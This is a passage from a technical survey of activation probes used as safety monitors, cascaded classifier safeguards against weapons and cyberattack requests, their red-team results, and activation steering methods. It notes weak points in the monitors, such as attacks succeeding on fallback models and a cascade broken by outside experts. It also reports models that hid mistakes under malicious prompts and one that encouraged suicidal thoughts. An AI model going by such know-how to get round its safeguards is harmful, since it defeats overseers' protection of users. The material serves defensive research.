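Anthropic's system has no upper threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier, made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

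$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, which means the exchange has about a one in three probability of being harmful. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, combining a probe with a Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers helped much less, and their scores agreed more closely than the probe's and the classifier's did. The team tuned the weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

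The table compares the system with three earlier ones. The exchange classifier is a single language model that reads each answer together with its prompt. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
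|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Much of the saving in compute comes from replacing the small language model in the first stage with a probe. The small model uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so a cascade of the two uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 0.055, or about an eighth of 0.43. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier.

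Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment in December 2025, running it on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers from early 2025. It would have refused slightly more than the two systems just before it, so its main advantage over those is that it uses less computation. Out of a million exchanges, it would escalate 55,000 and refuse 500. If only ten of the million were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms, though nobody knows the true number.

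Red-teamers, people paid to try to break the system, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But one vulnerability is too few to establish the ranking in the table. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about four on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests.

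More capable attackers may also succeed where these red-teamers failed. The paid red-teamers found no attack on the cascade of two language models that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Gemini's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that consulted Flash on less than 10% of prompts. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. They reported that it cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash, but in their main example it consulted Flash on 8% of prompts, which would cost about a twelfth as much if those prompts were of average length. The two cost figures may come from different threshold settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

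The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings of the cascade. The team also plotted the results by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the best setting looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The saving is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the gain in accuracy over Flash could be due to chance. As in the experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using the more expensive model more often didn't always help. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better at every cost than combining it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

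### Activation monitors in use in 2026

Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes against cyberattacks that Google has put into Gemini. The error rates they report come from test sets, not from the deployed probes.

Anthropic has published more about how its monitors act. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted users. In Fable, a probe screens the activations of all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A language model classifier's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether to block the conversation. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the same design in Claude Opus 5. In this design, the probe only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising harm,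 and the classifier has to distinguish attackers from other people interested in security. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's safeguards for biology also start with a fast topic classifier.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. A user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a wide safety margin and will block some benign uses while it improves the classifiers. For instance, Fable helps users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, although defenders sometimes have good reasons to examine those too.

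The fallback measurably reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cyber safeguards caused this drop on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It also notes that all the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. An operator who relies on a fallback therefore has to test it as thoroughly as the model it replaces.

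Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fewer than 5% therefore had at least one. This is not comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's filters cover more topics. Many of the alarms must have been avoidable, since Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

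Anthropic also uses activation monitors where an alarm has no effect on a user. To measure how often Fable's safeguards block defensive work, it sampled traffic that its linear probes had flagged as searches for vulnerabilities and had a language model grade the samples. Its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, also included large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning transcripts. In both cases a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it, so a probe too unreliable to block answers can still be useful.

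## Building a steering vector and applying it

Steering a model requires finding a vector and deciding where and how strongly to add it. Researchers developed the usual method in 2023 and 2024. Activation addition needed only one pair of prompts, but a vector from a single pair also contains every accidental difference between the two, such as their length or topic. Rimsky and colleagues therefore introduced contrastive activation addition in 2024, which averages over many pairs so that these differences largely cancel (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). Inference-time intervention also uses averages, one for each attention head it steers.

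### From contrasting prompts to a vector

For the bank that wants formal letters, the procedure looks like this:

1. Put the same questions to the model twice, once with an instruction to write formally and once with an instruction to write casually. The topics are then the same on both sides.
2. Discard the answers that don't follow the instruction.
3. Record the activations at several layers and average them over the tokens of each answer. Some methods use only the last token.
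4. At each layer, subtract the average of the casual answers $N$ from the average of the formal answers $P$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i.$$

5. Add the vector at each candidate layer in turn, usually at every token, and generate answers to new questions at several strengths.
6. Score the answers for formality and for quality, and keep the weakest setting that makes them formal enough.

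The negative examples can also be random texts, in which case the vector points from average writing to formal writing rather than from casual to formal.

The weights of a formality probe can also serve as a steering vector, and they require no extra training if the probe already exists. But training a probe finds the direction that best separates the two classes, which can differ a lot from the direction in which their means differ. Suppose formal and casual texts differ on average by 2 along one coordinate and by 0.5 along another, and the variance within each class is 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 2. The second coordinate gets the larger weight because it is less noisy. Adding this vector would push activations mainly along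 a coordinate on which real texts hardly vary, so the difference of means is usually the safer choice.

Both methods need examples with and without the property. If developers suspect that a model is deceptive but know no prompt that brings the deception out, they have no examples to contrast. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives this as the reason for using optimisation, which adjusts a vector by gradient descent until adding it produces a chosen output, and which can work with a single example. Optimised vectors can also have unexpected effects. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well toward their own task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task, so optimised vectors need to be tested in combination as well as separately.

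The remaining option is to train a network that turns a written description into a vector. Training takes thousands of example concepts, but the network can then produce a vector for a new concept from a one-sentence description.

### Adding, removing and capping

A server can do three things with a vector $v$ of length 1. It can add a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$, remove the component of $h$ along $v$, or cap that component at a threshold $\tau$:

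$$h + \alpha v, \qquad h - (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad h - \max(0,\; h \cdot v - \tau)\,v.$$

If $h = (2, -1, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the component of $h$ along $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.8$.

| Operation | Result | Component along $v$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 2) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Add $4v$ | (4.4, −1, 5.2) | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Remove the component | (0.32, −1, −0.24) | 0 | 1.1 |
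| Cap at 1 | (0.92, −1, 0.56) | 1 | 1.5 |

Addition shifts every token's activation by the same amount, however formal the text already is. Removal sets the component along the steering vector to zero for every token, but zero may not be neutral. If the component averages 2 on ordinary text, removing it gives ordinary text unusual activations, and setting it to 2 would disturb them less. Capping changes an activation only if its component exceeds the threshold. With the signs reversed, the same operation sets a minimum instead of a maximum.

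### Why strong steering garbles text

Adding $4v$ more than doubles the length of the activation in the example. Each attention and MLP block rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so lengthening the component along $v$ shrinks everything else. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ has length 1.08, which is 36% of the original activation's length but only 16% of the steered one's. Adding $20v$ instead would reduce it to 5%. The next block therefore receives a stronger formality signal and much weaker information about the sentence so far.

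A common remedy is to shrink the steered activation back to its original length. In the example this gives about (1.92, −0.44, 2.27), where the unrelated part is still less than half its former size. Shrinking does help in another way, because later layers add vectors of ordinary size to the stream, and these have less effect when the stream is twice as long as usual. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that such safeguards made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. It also reports that beyond a certain strength, the effect of steering levelled off while repetition rose sharply.

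Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the repetition with a simplified transformer. In it, the probability of a token under steering is proportional to $p\,e^{\alpha M}$. Here $p$ is the token's probability without steering, and $M$ measures how much likelier the token is in formal texts than in casual ones, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the model is about to close a letter and has only three words to choose from:

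| Strength $\alpha$ | "Regards" ($M = 1$) | "Sincerely" ($M = 2$) | "Cheers" ($M = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 34% | 63% | 2% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of the formal word "Regards" rises and then falls, because the most formal word eventually takes most of the probability. Most tokens in a real vocabulary follow this pattern, and under very strong steering the model can produce only a few different tokens. The team tested its predictions on eleven language models. Tokens unrelated to the property peak at lower strengths than related ones, so there is a range of strengths in which the text shows the property but still varies. That range depends on the prompt, which is one reason to adjust the strength while the model runs.

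A strength of 4 means little by itself, because activations have different lengths in different layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore adds $\alpha \lVert h \rVert v$, where $v$ has length 1, and tries values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On this scale, the addition in the example has a strength of 1.33. That is high but plausible, since *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. That paper trains a second model on ordinary activations and uses it to move steered activations back toward those the language model normally produces. On Llama 8B, this gave more fluent text that expressed the concept just as strongly.

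### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) automate the procedure for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer only needs to describe a trait in words, and the system obtains the contrasting activations and subtracts their means. Adding the vector with a negative strength suppresses the trait, which is useful if fine-tuning accidentally introduced it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait. Later work built ten such vectors, one for each end of each of the five dimensions in a standard personality model, and combined them by addition.

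Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to find what distinguishes a chatbot's default character from the others it can play. They had Claude write five instructions for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked three open models 240 questions under each instruction. This gave 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team kept a role only if at least ten answers were. The Assistant axis is the average activation in the model's default character minus the average over the roles it fully played.

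The team looked for the main direction in which the role vectors differ from one another. It closely resembled the axis, with a cosine of more than 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which gave them reason to think the axis was more than an artefact of the subtraction. The default character lay near one end of this main direction. Steering a little away from that end made the models more willing to claim they were someone else, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

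Models also drift along the axis without steering. Coding and how-to questions kept them in their default character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved them away from it. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues respond with a floor, which they call activation capping. When the component along the axis falls below a threshold, the server raises it to the threshold. Otherwise, the server leaves it unchanged. They report that this reduces harmful and bizarre answers without degrading the models' abilities, and it mitigated the harm in the conversation with the distressed user. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the threshold is the 25th percentile of the values in a set of calibration answers, and in Qwen3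 32B the operation runs at the eight layers from 46 to 53. The floor therefore changes about a quarter of the calibration activations.

That paper also found that thresholds set on English answers don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in some language fall below the English floor, the server will alter ordinary answers in that language. An operator with international users would have to calibrate a separate floor for each language.

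### Which layers, heads or single numbers to steer

Researchers often choose a layer by trying them all. Trying every attention head takes longer, because even a 7-billion-parameter model has about a thousand. Inference-time intervention ranks heads by how well a linear probe on each one separates true from false answers. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu et al., 2025) argues that a linear probe misses heads in which the relevant information is mixed with other information.

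The method trains a small autoencoder for each head. It compresses the head's activation at the last token into a short sequence of codes from a learned codebook, and an extra training objective separates the codes of true and false answers. Two small sequence models then learn which code sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. A head's score is the AUROC obtained when the ratio of the two models' likelihoods is used to tell true from false held-out answers. The server steers the highest-scoring heads with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, and steers more strongly on those with higher scores. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one at a time, though many can be trained in parallel.

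On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over inference-time intervention, and of 81.5% in the best case, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. That model answered 40.2% of the questions correctly without steering, 24.5% with inference-time intervention and 44.4% with the new method, so most of the 81.5% comes from avoiding the older method's damage to accuracy. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the older method fails on newer models because those models' attention heads share keys and values.

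Their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat show how much the choice of strength and heads matters. Without steering, it answered 28.5% correctly.

| Strength, with 48 heads | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | 30.5% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 32.1% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| Heads and strengths chosen by REAL | 32.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 37.0% | 42.8% | 35.6% |

Both methods improve and then get worse as the strength rises, but steering works at higher strengths when the heads are better chosen. At strengths of 5 and 10, the two methods are within about a point of each other. Results also improve and then get worse as more heads are steered. Steering all 1,024 heads at the same strength reduced accuracy to 17.8%, well below that of the unsteered model.

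Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and steer single numbers in an activation. A weight matrix multiplies each input number by its own column and adds up the results, so raising one number adds more of its column to the output. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, they tested every fourth of the 128 numbers on yes-or-no questions. Changing some numbers raised accuracy, and changing others lowered it. Changing only number 84 raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the best method that steered whole heads reached 73.7%. Number 84 was the best of 32 candidates, so luck probably accounts for part of its lead.

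AUSteer selects which numbers in the activations to change by counting, which avoids testing each one. For each pair of a good and a bad answer, it records which answer has the higher number. If a number is higher in the good answer in 80 of 100 pairs, its score is 0.8. These scores are comparable across layers, even though activations tend to grow with depth. AUSteer selects at most 100 numbers and multiplies each by $1 + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the score, or by $1 - \alpha r$ if the number is usually higher in bad answers. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a score of 0.8, a value of 1.5 becomes 2.1 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.14, so the change varies with the input instead of being a constant shift.

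On five sets of common-sense and maths questions, the better of AUSteer's two versions raised average accuracy from 56.0 to 61.3% for Llama 2 7B Chat (the best competing method reached 59.5%), from 78.2 to 84.0% for Gemma 2 9B (82.1%) and from 78.6 to 83.2% for Qwen3 8B (80.8%). These leads are slightly inflated because they use whichever version did better on each model. One version steers attention heads and the other steers MLPs. On Gemma, choosing at random which numbers to change gave 79.1%, so the selection matters most. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed vector lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. All these tasks have short, checkable answers, and steering a style or a character may require changing more numbers.

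### A different push for every token

A fixed vector moves every token's activation in the same direction. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop this restriction. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network that reads a description of a concept $c$ and the current activations, and then computes a direction for each token. The server takes a short step in that direction, asks the network again from the new position and repeats:

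$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \delta \, g\big(h^{(k)},\, k\delta,\, c\big), \qquad \delta = T/N.$$

Here $g$ is the trained network, $N$ is the number of steps, normally three, and $T$ acts as the steering strength. If the network always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary addition with strength $T$. The network trains on texts that show the concept, with no contrasting texts, and the language model's weights stay fixed. During training, $T$ varies at random between 0.5 and 2 so the operator can change it later.

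The team tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark with thousands of concepts. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluently it reads. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores only 1.0, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept if the answer then reads badly or ignores the instruction.

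| Method | Gemma 2 2B, concepts from training | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, concepts from training | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| HyperSteer, a network that writes one vector per request | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| ReFT-r1, trained separately for each concept | 0.51 | – | 0.63 | – |
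| Difference of means | 0.18 | – | 0.32 | – |

On AxBench, the difference of means does very badly and the separately trained ReFT-r1 does much better, which is a point in favour of optimisation. Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method that consistently beats prompting. Its lead is large on the 2B model but only 0.02 on the 9B model with new concepts, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.05 that they report for FLAS on the smaller model. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, and AxBench's creators never published their list of new concepts, so FLAS was probably tested on different ones.

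The network's steps do curve, and its pushes for two tokens of the same text have an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. But curved paths explain only part of the success, because FLAS still scored 0.84 on the 2B model with a single step, higher than prompting. FLAS requires a network of 98 million trained parameters for a 2-billion-parameter model, extra computation at every token and a new training run for each language model.

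### A steering vector hidden in a weight edit

Editing a model's weights can also steer it, without a hook. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small open model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights, without training. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The unedited model had a known fault of repeating itself until it ran out of tokens, which happened on 93% of the problems. The edit reduced this to 33%.

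Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that goes round in circles. It recorded the residual stream on both and subtracted the averages, which gave a direction $u$ for looping. This is the standard recipe for a steering vector. Astra then changed columns $w_j$ of the MLP's output matrix in layers 15 and 19:

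$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ on every column stops the MLP from writing along $u$, just as a hook would by removing that component from its output at every token. This raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%. In the final version, Astra used $\alpha = 6$ on the 64 columns per layer that contributed most to looping, so a column that used to add 0.2 along $u$ now adds −1.0. The same edit with a random direction reached only 12.5% accuracy.

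Since every edited column changes by a multiple of $u$, the edit adds $(s \cdot a_t)\,u$ to the residual stream at token $t$, where $a_t$ holds the activations of the MLP's neurons and $s$ is the fixed list of multiples, one per column. The direction is always the same, and the text determines how much of it the model adds. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore classify the edit as input-dependent steering rather than a new kind of programming. They improved on it by training $s$, and found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry computed $s$ in a few minutes with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours on that part. His version matched Astra's scores with an eighth as many changed weights.

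Adding constant vectors can be enough to stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a small number of weights in the first three layers and found that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as the most important part of that change. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the fine-tuned versions scored 39 to 46%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. Astra's edit did better at 32,768 tokens, and combining it with half-strength fine-tuning did better still, at 62.2%.

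None of these edits taught the model mathematics. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited Qwen already scores 44 to 52% in its default mode, with long reasoning off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score only from 6.8 to 7.7%.

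## Steering only when it is needed, and only as much

A steering vector added at a constant strength changes every answer, including the ones that needed no change. If the bank's assistant already writes some letters formally, the vector makes those letters even stiffer. A refusal vector, which makes a model decline requests, does more damage. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B refused a harmful prompt as intended but also declined to name two countries that use the euro.

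Finding a constant strength that works is also hard. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer. They used 50 prompts, two kinds of vector and up to 45 strengths, which gave 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled an answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Across all strengths, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. For some concepts, answers went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths. The range that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

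### A gate for the whole answer

Conditional activation steering, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ detects the kind of prompt, and a behaviour vector $v$ changes the answer. The server reads the activation $h$ at one layer, projects it onto $c$ and computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection:

$$s = \mathrm{sim}\!\left(h,\ \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c\right).$$

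If $s$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the server adds $\alpha v$ at the layers chosen for steering and keeps doing so for the rest of the answer. Otherwise it changes nothing. With the earlier example of $h = (2, -1, 2)$ and $c = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the projection has length 2.8 and the activation has length 3, so $s$ is 0.93. In practice, the team also applies tanh, a nonlinear function, to the projection.

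To detect harmful prompts, the researchers generated 4,050 prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. The condition vector is the direction along which the activations of the two sets vary most. A grid search then chooses the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether a match falls above or below that threshold, because at some layers a low similarity indicates a match. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

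An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse a prompt if it matches either adult content or social stereotypes. The operator can also reverse the rule, so that an assistant for legal questions refuses everything else. The bank could steer toward formality only when a customer asks for a letter. But once the condition is met, every later token is steered by the same amount.

### A target for each token

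In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) decide for each token whether to steer and how strongly. They tested this on models with malicious system prompts. Some prompts told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and others told it to be dismissive toward people in distress.

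For honesty, they trained a linear classifier on the average activations of honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the steering direction $v$, and its constant gives a boundary $m$ along that direction. The server computes each token's projection $\rho = h \cdot v$ and leaves the token alone if $\rho \ge m$. If $\rho < m$, it applies one of two corrections:

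$$h' = h + (t - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v.$$

The first moves the token to a fixed target $t$. The second, with $\alpha = 1$, moves it to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 1 and the target is 4, and compare both with a constant push of 3:

| Token's projection | After a constant push | After target steering | After mirror steering |
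|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Target steering moves a token at 0.8 by 3.2 but does not move a token at 1.1. Mirror steering avoids this jump because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

The settings that worked best were much stronger than these. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, though the standard deviation is that of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single-token values. Mirror steering used $\alpha = 4$, which moves a token that was below the boundary to seven times as far above it.

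A language model scored Llama 3.3 70B's answers from 0 to 100. The first coherence column is for the honesty test and the second is for the compassion test.

| System prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, constant push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
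| Malicious prompt, target steering | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

A constant push produced at least as much of the desired behaviour as selective steering. On Qwen3.6 27B, it restored much more honesty, scoring 80 against 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering. But the constant push had worse side effects. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, it steadily reduced Llama's coherence, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, whereas it stayed stable under mirror steering.

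All these figures come from steering both the prompt's tokens and the answer's. When the team steered only the answer, Llama's honesty reached only 38 to 42. They suspect that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the answer begins.

The honesty direction also worked in situations unlike the training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 54% to 81% with target steering, 76% with mirror steering and 77% with a constant push. In the game Among Us, where two impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with mirror steering. Worse play by the impostors may explain part of the 95%, since target steering toward honesty also lowered the same model's score on MMLU,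 a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to honesty rather than worse play because they say these methods leave the model's abilities intact.

They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, after which 41% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Using the direction from the original model, target steering reduced this to 24% and mirror steering to 21%. The direction evidently still worked after the fine-tuning, but making the model more honest eliminated only about half of the misaligned answers.

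### Feedback across the layers

A correction at layer 10 passes through all the later layers, which may amplify it, shrink it or turn it in another direction. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, take this into account with a method that engineers use to keep machines on course. They treat the layers as time steps. If $z_k$ is the newest token's activation before layer $k$, $\phi_k$ the computation of that layer and $u_k$ the steering added after it, then

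$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

The layer is nonlinear, so they approximate it near a reference path, which is the average activation $\bar z_k$ on examples of the desired behaviour. The Jacobian $A_k$ is the matrix of slopes at that point. Each entry gives how much one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For a small deviation $\delta_k$ from the path,

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx A_k \delta_k + u_k.$$

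A linear quadratic regulator chooses the corrections that minimise

$$\delta_T^\top Q_T \delta_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \left(\delta_k^\top Q_k \delta_k + u_k^\top R_k u_k\right).$$

The matrices $Q$ set the penalty for being off target, and $R$ sets the penalty for steering. The best correction is $u_k = -K_k \delta_k$. The gains $K_k$ follow from a calculation that starts at the last layer with $S_T = Q_T$ and works backwards:

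$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k).$$

Suppose a model has one number per activation and two layers, each of which enlarges any shortfall by 20%, so $A = 1.2$. If all penalties equal 1, the gain at the second layer is $1 \times 1.2 / (1 + 1) = 0.6$. Then $S_2 = 1 + 1.2 \times 1 \times (1.2 - 0.6) = 1.72$, and the gain at the first layer is $1.72 \times 1.2 / 2.72 = 0.76$. The table shows what happens to a token that starts 1 unit short of its target.

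| Penalty on steering | Push after layer 1 | Shortfall before layer 2 | Push after layer 2 | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 1.20 | – | 1.44 |
| $R = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| $R = 4$ | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The first push is larger because an early shortfall would grow. The second push depends on the shortfall the server measures at that point, so it also corrects any error at the first layer.

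In the real model, the server measures only the component along a feature direction $v_k$, the normalised difference of means between desired and undesired examples. The target is $\lambda \mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the distance between the two means at that layer and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The correction is

$$u_k = (\lambda \mu_k - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

There is no gate. If the component is above the target, the correction changes sign and pushes it down.

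Computing Jacobians for every prompt would take too long, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dominant parts of Gemma 2 2B's Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, where steering often works best, the similarity was only about 0.5, even for prompts on the same subject.

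When Llama 3 8B continued 1,000 online text fragments, the method still cut the share of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic from 5.1% to 0.12%, without lowering the model's MMLU score. The best competing method reduced the share to 0.56%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share fell less sharply, from 5.6% to 1.1%. Steering Qwen2.5 32B toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA raised its combined score for truth and informativeness from 55 to 85, but lowered its MMLU score from 83 to 75.

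Much of the benefit may come from measuring the error rather than from the Jacobians. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a PID controller, which uses no model of the layers and reacts only to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. On Qwen2.5 32B, it reduced toxicity to 0.28%, compared with 0.22% for the regulator. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the PID controller produced incoherent text on most models at high values of $\lambda$, while the regulator mostly did not. However, the same $\lambda$ has a stronger effect with the PID controller, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar toxicity. On Gemma 2 9B, the PID controller reached 1.0% toxicity with 63% distinct word pairs, and the regulator reached 1.5% with 56%. On Llama 3 8B, the regulator did better on both measures.

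### What the error bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activation can stray from the reference path:

$$\lVert \delta_k \rVert \le \lVert \Phi_{k,1} \rVert \lVert \delta_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} L_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 \right).$$

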